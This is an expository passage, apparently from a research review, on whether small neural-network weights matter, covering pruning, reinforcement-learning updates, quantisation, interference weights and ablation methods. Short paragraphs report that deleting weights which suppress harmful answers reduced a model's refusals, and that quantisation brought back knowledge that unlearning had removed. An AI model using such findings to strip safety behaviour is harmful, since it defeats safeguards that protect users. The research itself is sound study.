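Reasoning models write out long working before they give an answer, and recent work shows that pruning affects them unevenly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned six such models with up to 14 billion parameters, mainly using SparseGPT. The largest scored as follows, in percent:

| Test | Full model | 50% pruned | 60% pruned |
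|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 88.4 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2 | 62.4 | 37.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 54.2 | 35.8 | 26.7 |

At 50% sparsity, the model lost 7% of its MATH-500 score and 34% of its AIME score. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports similarly uneven losses for another pruned model, which lost 1.9 points on grade-school word problems, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. The pruned model also wrote more, and its working on the word problems grew from 386 to 799 tokens.

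These results resemble what Yin and colleagues found, but in newer models and with a better pruning method. Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the pruned models failed. They took the MATH-500 problems that a full 7-billion-parameter model had solved and gave them to its pruned versions. Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but the model kept going, often in a loop, until it ran out of tokens.

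The pruned model could still predict where to stop reasoning at 60% sparsity, but not at 70%. The researchers fed it the full model's correct solutions to AIME problems and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-reasoning token where the full model had stopped. This was 0.96 at 60% sparsity and 0.04 at 70%. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, chosen to push the pruned model towards finishing, improved accuracy without changing any weights. For the 14-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity, average accuracy over the three tests rose from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the full model.

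So a large part of the loss on hard tasks, though clearly not all of it, was a failure to stop. Training small adapters on the surviving weights raised the smaller model's programming score at 60% sparsity from 14.7% to 33.4%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy pruning had destroyed some capability. But the training used solutions written by the 14-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model may have learned something new as well as recovering what it had lost.

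Models also fail to stop when researchers remove larger parts without regard to the size of individual weights. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that answers fail to end properly much more often once more than 15% to 20% of a model's neurons are removed. Removing whole layers also harms arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning could not fully restore it. Because several kinds of damage impair reasoning, the harm from pruning small weights is weak evidence about those weights in particular.

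### Rare facts and safety behaviour

Pruning seems likely to make models fail on rare facts, but these failures are hard to interpret. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studied unpruned models and found that they encode facts from little-read Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but recall them less reliably. If a pruned model can no longer state a rare fact, the remaining weights may still encode it, and pruning may have damaged only the model's ability to recall it.

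Average loss can miss a change of this kind, as an experiment on attention heads shows. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used Wikipedia text to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The pruned model reproduced less memorised text word for word, yet its perplexity on the Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82. A researcher who checked only perplexity would conclude that the chosen heads did nothing useful, although they had helped the model recall specific passages. The method selected whole heads, so the result does not show how large the weights involved were.

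Safety behaviour can depend on a small number of weights, which need not be small in magnitude. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used a signed score to find weights that promote harmful answers and others that suppress them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets overlapped by 0.02%, and deleting the weights that suppress harmful answers reduced refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead removed weights that contributed to unsafe answers, which raised the refusal rate on a test of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%.

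Researchers can select weights for other skills in the same way. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), deleting parameters chosen for their role in mathematics substantially lowered maths scores but left general-knowledge and reading scores fairly stable. In all these experiments, the researchers chose weights for their function. The results show that a few weights can matter a great deal to one behaviour, but not that those weights have small magnitudes.

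How concentrated a behaviour is in particular weights also depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to restore safe behaviour through its other parts. This cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%.

### Do small weights hold hard skills?

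Pruning small weights might hurt hard tasks more because hard skills are stored disproportionately in those weights, or because hard tasks are more sensitive to any disturbance of the same size.

Two simple calculations show how slack could produce the whole pattern even if the deleted weights stored no skill. Suppose pruning adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the margin between the correct answer and the runner-up. If the margin is 4 on an easy question and 1 on a hard one, the noise reverses the easy answer about 3 times in 100,000 and the hard one 16% of the time. Similarly, if pruning adds a 0.01% chance of an unrecoverable error at each token, a 400-token answer fails about 4% of the time and a 10,000-token answer fails 63% of the time.

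Several of the results above fit this explanation. Noise spread across all the weights hurt the hard digit pair more, and removing neurons or layers damaged reasoning in much the same way as removing weights. An appendix result from Yin and colleagues fits too. They compressed each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions. This doesn't single out small weights, but performance again declined steadily as compression increased, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96.

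To decide between the explanations, we need to compare removing the smallest weights with removing random weights of equal total norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If a matrix's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 20% account for about 0.4% of the sum of squares, whereas a random 20% account for about 20%. Random pruning at the same sparsity therefore disturbs the matrix much more, so it will look worse whether or not the small weights hold anything special. An equal-norm control would delete a random 0.4% of the weights.

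That control changes far fewer weights, which might itself matter. A second control would match both the number of weights changed and the norm of the change. It would take the values that pruning subtracts from the smallest weights, shuffle them, and subtract them from randomly chosen weights. The researcher would then run easy and hard tasks on every version of the model. If hard skills are stored in small weights, the gap between hard and easy tasks should be wider after deleting the smallest weights than after either control. If hard tasks merely tolerate less change to the weights, the gap should be about the same in all three cases.

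Yin and colleagues did not include such a control. In their digit experiments, Jankowski and colleagues matched the random deletion on the number of weights but not on their norm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses a random control matched on magnitude. This works because the weights under test were selected by function and other weights of similar size exist. The same design cannot work for the smallest weights in a model, because no others are as small.

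The pruning results support the conclusion that small weights as a group contribute to what language models do, and that the contribution is easier to see on hard tasks. Until someone runs the comparison, we can't conclude from these results that hard skills are located in those weights.

### Where reinforcement learning makes its changes

Another approach is to look at which weights change as a model learns. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the stored weights of released models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. They found that 36% to 92% of the weights had not changed at all. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, only 0.6% to 18.8% were unchanged.

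The changed weights overlapped with the model's low-magnitude weights more than chance would predict, and with its principal weights less. The researchers find principal weights by approximating each matrix with its few strongest directions and picking the largest entries of the approximation. Principal weights tend to be large in the original matrix too, but they can be small.

Rounding complicates the finding because it can erase small updates to large weights. Developers commonly store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight binary digits of precision whatever the size of the number. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart, so if training adds 0.0005 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are only 0.000061 apart, so the same update moves the stored weight by eight steps. As a rule, an update changes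 the stored weight only if it exceeds about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size.

The format alone could therefore make learning look concentrated in small weights. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, the model received 1,280 updates at a learning rate of one millionth. If each update moves a weight by about the learning rate in a random direction, the weight typically ends up about 0.000036 from where it started, whatever its size. That is just enough to change a stored weight of 0.01, which needs a movement of about 0.000031, but not a stored weight of 0.02, which needs about 0.000061.

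Zhu and colleagues recognise this effect. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change. But they argue that rounding only amplifies a real preference, since their software keeps the optimiser's running values in 32 bits. They cite five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In one layer, the sets of weights changed by different runs had an average overlap of about 0.58 (the number changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either), against about 0.43 for random sets of the same sizes. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns. The overlap suggests a real preference, but rounding would also produce some of it, because small changes would show up in the same small weights in every run.

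Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training after rotating the value matrices in the attention heads of selected layers. They applied a matching rotation to the output matrices, so each head still computed the same thing. In the rotated layers, the locations of the weight changes matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in the other layers remained high. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers learning. The experiment also shows that which weights change depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, much as magnitude depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

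The strongest evidence that small weights can carry new learning comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on which changes are visible. Researchers repeated the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model several times, letting only some of the weights change in each run. The scores below are averages over four maths tests.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
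|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Low-magnitude | 58.6% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Low-magnitude or non-principal | 74.0% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Training only the low-magnitude weights came within a point of full training and did better than training a larger random selection of weights. Training only the principal weights did worst. Zhu and colleagues also tracked how far each model's output probabilities moved from their starting point. The run that trained only low-magnitude or non-principal weights followed full training most closely.

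The differences are modest, however. Training the low-magnitude weights scored 1.4 points higher than training a random selection after 320 steps, and 0.9 points higher after 500. Individual tests are also noisy. The low-magnitude run's MATH-500 score fell slightly between the two checkpoints even as its average rose. The "low-magnitude" group includes more than half of the weights eligible for training, far more than the smallest 10% or 15% that Yin and colleagues could often delete. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work almost as well when it changes only the smaller weights, but it gives no reason to think that the very smallest ones are special.

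### Small weights and small changes

A small weight is different from a small change to a weight. If training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.5205, the weight is large and the change is small. Magnitude pruning would probably keep this weight, along with the change. Rounding it to the nearest 0.1 would give 0.5, which is close to the weight but loses the change.

Machine unlearning is a clear example of small weight changes altering a model's behaviour. It is further training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantising the model afterwards can bring the knowledge back. One model trained on the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 on a test of reproducing them. Unlearning reduced the score to 13.0, but 4-bit quantisation raised it to 75.6.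 A model never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before quantisation and 13.6 after, so quantisation was not creating the knowledge.

Unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits changed little. One method that didn't try to preserve them still scored zero after 4-bit quantisation, but only because it had ruined the model.

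The explanation given by Zhang and colleagues is that unlearning makes very small changes, in order to avoid collateral damage. In the simplest kind of quantisation, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Both 0.52 and 0.5205 round to 0.5 at 4 bits, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

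Even a tiny change to a weight can survive quantisation if the weight starts close enough to a rounding boundary, so changes smaller than half a step don't always disappear, as *QUAIL* (2026) says they do. If weights are spread evenly within each step, a change of 0.0005 alters about 0.5% of the rounded values at 4 bits and 8% at 8 bits. This is consistent with the finding that unlearning mostly survived 8-bit quantisation but not 4-bit.

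Later work confirms the effect, though its size varies. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that retained knowledge of a set of news articles rose from about 13% to 54% after 4-bit quantisation. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned for every gradient-based method tested, but recovery scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07. It proposes concentrating the update in fewer weights. If the update's total norm is fixed, changing |C| weights instead of all d makes each change √(d/|C|) times larger. Using 1% of the weights therefore makes each change ten times larger and more likely to survive rounding.

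These small changes work together much like the aligned weights described earlier. A model that recites a novel can differ from one that doesn't only by adjustments too small to notice on any single weight. Removing the small weights wouldn't necessarily remove these adjustments, because many of them may be on large weights. Someone who examined the large weights one by one could still miss the behaviour, even if they looked at every relevant weight.

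### Where a skill was learned and what it depends on

For several reasons, deleting small weights would not necessarily delete what a model learned through reinforcement learning, even though that training changes small weights.

Deleting a weight removes much more than the change training made to it. Suppose reinforcement learning moves a weight from 0.0100 to 0.0105. Deleting the weight removes the original 0.0100 as well as the 0.0005 that was added. If reasoning then gets worse, the cause might be the loss of the original 0.0100, which could have been supporting grammar or arithmetic. To test what the model learned from reinforcement learning, a researcher would set the weight back to 0.0100 instead of to zero.

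The restricted training runs also do not show that a skill has to be in small weights. Even the run that could change only principal weights came within four points of full training, so much of the same performance could be reached without changing the other weights. When all the weights are free to change, training may duplicate some of what the model learns across large and small weights. Deleting the small ones would then leave a working copy in the large ones.

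A skill can also depend on weights that did not change while the model learned it. In Yin and colleagues' freezing experiments, fine-tuning succeeded with most of the small weights fixed, but removing small weights beforehand made the result worse. Reinforcement learning might likewise make small adjustments that help the model use its existing abilities better, and those abilities could rely on weights anywhere in the network.

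A direct test would take a model trained by reinforcement learning and compare the effects of restoring a set of small weights to their values from before that training and setting the same weights to zero. If restoring them removed the gain in reasoning and left other abilities intact, the gain would depend on changes to those weights. If only setting them to zero did damage, the weights would be important for something the model learned earlier. The pruning results of Nguyen and colleagues can't answer this, because their models learned to reason from worked examples, and the paper leaves open whether models trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same way.

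## A fully expanded small model: size against measured effect

Deleting weights in bulk shows what a group of them contributes, but not which connections in the group matter. In a small enough network, researchers can list every connection and measure what each one does. These connections are virtual weights, which link distant units directly, rather than the weights the network stores. A diagram of a network's strongest connections usually shows the large virtual weights, so the diagram's usefulness depends on whether the network relies on them.

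### Why crowded features create interference weights

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles when there are more features than dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If few features are active at once, a negative bias and a ReLU can remove most of these unwanted signals.

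Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. It compresses the inputs with a 2×5 matrix W and recovers them with the transpose of W. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and each is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to each of the other two features.

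The model adds a bias of −0.31 to each output and then applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the model outputs 0.69 for that feature and zero for the rest. But if the first and third features are both active, each comes to 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU sets both to zero, and the inactive second feature comes out at 0.31. The task needs only the five virtual weights of 1. The other twenty are interference weights, which exist because ten stored numbers have to produce 25 virtual weights.

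Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was active 2% of the time. It has 10,000 virtual weights, of which the task needs 100. If every feature had a direction of length 1, WᵀW would have at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues summing to 100, so their squares would sum to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squares of the virtual weights have the same sum, and the 100 useful weights would contribute only 100, leaving at least 400 for the 9,900 interference weights. The interference weights would therefore have a root mean square of at least 0.2, however long the network trained.

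A weight of 1 still stands out from a background of 0.2, so a size threshold would work in this model. Training the model again from a different random start and comparing the two runs also separates the real weights from the interference weights. Olah and colleagues found that the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

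Real language models are harder, because some features have real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model that has to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, while passing everything through 16 dimensions. A is a fixed matrix of ideal connections, and v is −0.1 for every output. Only about 205 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero, and they can take any value between 0 and 1. In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlap strongly in size.

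A rough calculation shows why. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a positive or negative overlap of about 0.25. If an output should respond to one input with a weight of 0.8, the simplest solution is for it to read along that input's direction. It then also responds to every other input, with a weight of around 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. About a fifth of the real weights are smaller than that, so no cut-off can keep all the real weights and drop all the interference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) explains that when features share space at both ends of a connection, the spillover from one connection to another is the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets.

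Olah and colleagues consider more than one way to define interference. One is to compare each virtual weight with the value it would have if the network could train its virtual weights directly. Another, which later work adopted, is to remove each weight and record the change in loss.

Removing one weight at a time can miss interactions between weights. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model and removed many virtual weights together. To reproduce the original behaviour, they had to hold the compressing matrix fixed during training. They learned a ranking of the weights by repeatedly choosing a random number to keep, suppressing the rest, and adjusting the ranking to lower the loss. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full network. The interference weights in this model are therefore harmful as a group, and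 they can be found. The learned ranking identified the real weights far better than ranking by size did.

### A language model with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a transformer trained on about 98 million tokens of real text (English and code). The model has 2.9 million parameters, one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

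The researchers replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which is a wider layer trained to imitate the original using features that are easier to interpret. It has 4,096 features. They added back whatever the transcoder got wrong as a separate correction, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. They then multiplied out the matrices along every route through the network, which produced six families of virtual weights:

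| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or its position | Output score | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Output score | 16.8 million |
| Current token or its position | Feature | 21.0 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Output score | 83.9 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | 104.9 million |

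The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters, but the expansion adds no freedom to the network. For example, the 21 million connections from tokens and positions to output scores all come from directions in a 256-dimensional stream, so the network can't set each one independently.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would move if a weight were absent:

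½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the 4,096 output scores, and p is the model's output probabilities. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the text. A weight that raised every score equally would have zero effectiveness, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The formula is a second-order estimate, in nats, of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. It builds on the curvature-based pruning scores.

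For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of token j, the formula becomes

½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activity of the source, for instance 1 if the source token is present and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a weight of 3 raises the score of a continuation that still has a probability of only 0.00001, because other parts of the network oppose it. A second weight, of 1, raises the score of a continuation with a probability of 0.3. When their source is present, the large weight contributes 0.000045 nats and the small one 0.105. The weight that is a third of the size is about 2,300 times as effective.

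Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, and it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight into the score of token j, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the last term applies only if j is the correct next token. Removing the weight of 1 in the example lowers its token's probability from 0.30 to 0.14. The loss rises by 0.79 nats if that token was correct and falls by 0.21 nats if it wasn't. The weight is therefore helpful on average only if the token really follows more than about 21% of the time.

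Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to estimate whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Calculating helpfulness for every weight required too much compute, so they estimated it for random samples of weights over a billion tokens.

### The largest weights and the useful ones

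In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict that "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output score raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has is harmful, because it takes probability away from tokens that might be correct. But the rest of the network keeps "utions" improbable, so the weight's effectiveness is only about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

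Sorting the same weights by effectiveness gives a sensible list of continuations in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second. The example involves only tokens and output scores, so a badly chosen set of features can't explain the misleading connection.

The model predicted "E" because all three routes through the network gave it a fairly high score, although it was not the top output of any of them. The top output was " Mrs" for the direct route from the current token and position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the feed-forward layer. A diagram showing only the top output of each route would therefore leave out "E".

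Large virtual weights are not always misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights are helpful ones that raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. The largest weights of another feature, for the ends of European words, especially French ones, raise the scores of Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

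The clearest example of a threshold dropping something useful is a feature that responds strongly only to newlines, mostly in blocks of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but as described earlier, a second route through attention nearly cancels these contributions. Together the two routes never supply more than about 30% of the input needed to switch the feature on. The direct weight from the newline token is positive but small, and ranks far below the largest inputs.

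Turner and colleagues worked out how the feature recognises newlines. Attention supplies a strong signal whenever the surrounding text looks like the right kind of code, whether the current token is a newline or a space. Large negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature off when the current token is one of them. As an invented example, suppose the feature needs an input of 5 and attention supplies 6. A newline adds 0.2, which brings the total to 6.2 and switches the feature on. A space subtracts 4, which leaves 2, so the feature stays off.

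The most helpful token inputs to this feature are the negative whitespace weights, which make it selective by inhibiting it, and the small newline weight. A diagram of the feature's largest positive inputs would include the position weights but omit both of these. A threshold on absolute size would keep the whitespace weights but still drop the newline weight.

Scores based on activity can also miss inhibition. A simple calculation multiplies each weight by its input and counts only active targets, so it scores the whitespace weight as zero when the feature is off. Yet in the example, removing the −4 would raise the total from 2 to 6 and switch the feature on. To catch such cases, Turner and colleagues recalculated each feature's activity without the weight in question.

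### Removing weights by size and by effect

These examples are a few connections among millions, so Turner and colleagues also studied the weights in aggregate. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness separated them better, but only among the most effective weights. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no effect on the loss.

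Size is a poor guide to effectiveness partly because it varies much less. For the weights from "IN" to the output scores, the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the highest. The effectiveness values have no gap that would provide a natural cut-off.

The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen.

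| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among all 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore undoes about 0.2% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level of sparsity. It was also worse within each family, except among the negative weights from features to output scores.

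This is strong evidence that discarding a large set of weights can have little effect on average, provided the weights are chosen by measured effect rather than size. But too many weights remain to read. When the researchers kept only about 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

A random sample of 7,765 weights suggests why. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Some of the positive averages were too close to zero to be statistically significant, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. If the sample is representative, only 52.4% of all the weights are not helpful, so the 70% that could be removed with so little harm must include many helpful ones.

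The total helpfulness is much more concentrated. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the summed positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Another 34% of the weights, more than 110 million, would account for the last 1%. Harmful weights are nearly as common as helpful ones, but their summed effect in the sample was about a thirteenth as large.

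These estimates are less certain than the pruning results. The 2.43% corresponds to fewer than 200 weights in the sample, so a few unusually helpful ones could shift it. The sums also ignore interactions between weights, which the pruning experiment included by removing weights together.

### What the tiny model leaves open

The model has only one layer, which makes the measurements possible but limits what we can learn from them about larger models. In a deep network, a connection can affect the output through many later layers, and there are many more virtual weights. Turner and colleagues don't expect their measures to scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for connections directly to output scores.

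The model also has no normalisation, so each route from input to output is a fixed product of matrices. In most language models, normalisation makes a connection's contribution depend on the size of the whole residual stream, which varies with context. The same virtual weight could therefore be important in one context and negligible in another. Removing one connection would also change the scale of the others.

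Both measures are averages over the training text, so they can miss rare uses, just as average loss can. About 16 million weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero, meaning they had no measured effect on half a billion tokens of this text, but they could still affect other inputs.

An engineer can't edit a single virtual weight in the original model. Removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" would require changing the direction of one of the two tokens, and each direction also determines thousands of other connections. The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that someone could delete 70% of the model's 2.9 million parameters, and it isn't direct evidence about the small stored weights that pruning removes. The evidence applies to diagrams of connections, where someone can leave out a virtual weight by not drawing its line.

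The large number of helpful weights may partly reflect how the researchers described the model. They listed connections between individual tokens and features, but the network might compute with groups, such as tokens that end words and tokens that begin them. A description in terms of groups could need far fewer connections. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* instead proposes training the replacement model so that most of its virtual weights are exactly zero. This avoids a threshold, but someone must still check that the replacement works the same way as the original.

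### Whether interference can be ignored

Interference weights are part of the running network, but they seem like good candidates for the discarded set because they contribute nothing useful to the task. Olah and colleagues think people studying a model's alignment can probably ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than real weights. They also write that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. In their view, the answer may determine whether anyone can understand a model's weights as a whole, without studying one prompt at a time.

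One reason for doubt is that interference can add up on unusual inputs. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the unwanted signals have mixed signs, so they partly cancel. An attacker who chooses the input can make the signs match. Suppose the attacker can change the input to the toy model, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions, by a vector of length 0.1. Without interference, this shifts an output by at most 0.1 before the ReLU. If the interference is at its theoretical minimum and spread evenly, the squared weights into each output sum to 5, so the attacker can shift it by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

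Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy models of the same size. The models generally became easier to attack as superposition increased, although they became less vulnerable when features formed opposite pairs. Training the models to resist attacks also reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that such training made the models drop features, and that the dropped features tended to be those with the most harmful interference.

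In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes and calculated the best adversarial attack from the overlaps between directions. Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched the calculation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the classifier had one dimension per class. The survey also cautions that the evidence from deeper networks is correlational, and that superposition may not be necessary for such attacks.

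These experiments with deliberate attacks on inputs show that a set of connections can be useless on average and still control the output on chosen inputs. The measurements by Turner and colleagues can't show how often this happens in their language model, because they average over ordinary text, where such inputs would be rare or absent. None of the attack experiments shows a language model developing a harmful goal or plan through its interference weights.

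## Ablation experiments: how the way of removing a part changes the verdict

Researchers usually call a part of a network useless when removing it hardly changes the output. But the layers after it still need an input, so removing a part means choosing something to put in its place. That choice can determine whether the part looks essential or useless.

### What each replacement tests

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common ways of removing a part. *Zero ablation* sets the part's output to zero, which removes everything the part supplies, including any constant. Pruning a weight zero-ablates that weight's contribution. Pruning the small weight on a massive channel described earlier removes a constant contribution of about 0.64, which carries no information about the prompt.

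*Mean ablation* replaces the part's output with its average over a dataset. It tests whether the output's variation from prompt to prompt matters. Constants are preserved, so replacing the contribution of 0.64 with its mean changes nothing.

*Resample ablation* replaces the part's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The part does produce this value, which may not be true of the mean, but the value can conflict with what other parts represent about the current input. In *counterfactual ablation*, the researcher chooses the other input, usually a near copy of the prompt that differs only in the detail under study, to test whether the part carries that detail.

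Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the part's output with the constant that keeps the network's output as close as possible to the original. This measures how well the rest of the network can do when the part provides no information about the input.

Suppose two parts of a network write numbers h and k that mark the kind of text: 6 for prose and 10 for computer code. Four prompts in five are prose. Later layers get the answer from elsewhere, but they subtract the difference between the two numbers from the margin, which is

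3 − |h − k|

(Two ReLU units can compute the absolute difference.) In the intact network h and k always agree, so the margin is 3 and every answer is correct. The table shows what happens if we replace h and leave k alone. We search for the optimised constant by maximising the number of correct answers.

| Replacement | New h | Margin on prose | Margin on code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −7 | 0% |
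| Random other prompt | 6 or 10 | 3 or −1 | −1 or 3 | 68% |
| Mean | 6.8 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 80% |
| Optimised constant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Paired prompt of the same kind | Unchanged | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Judged by accuracy, the part looks essential under zero ablation and unnecessary under optimal ablation. The answer never depended on information from h, so all the harm comes from replacing h with a misleading value. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information the network needed. Overall accuracy also doesn't show all the damage. Under mean ablation, the network gets 80% of the answers right but fails on every code prompt, and the optimised constant cuts the margin from 3 to 1 without changing any answer.

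Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its result is the average of theirs. In the example, a constant 6 gets 80% of the answers right and a constant 10 gets 20%. Using the first 80% of the time and the second 20% gets 68% of the answers right.

They also measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that appears only once. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, replacing the output with an optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical part's apparent importance under those three methods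 therefore came from the replacement value. Even the damage from the optimised constant may overstate a part's importance, because sometimes every available constant is misleading.

Replacing only the component of the activations along one direction can also create a route that the network otherwise never uses. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) discuss a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The first unit equals x but has an outgoing weight of 0. The second has an outgoing weight of 2 but is always 0. The third equals x and has an outgoing weight of 1, so it produces the entire output.

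On an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace their component along the direction midway between the first two units with its value on an input of 5. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. Yet deleting either of the first two units would not change the output.

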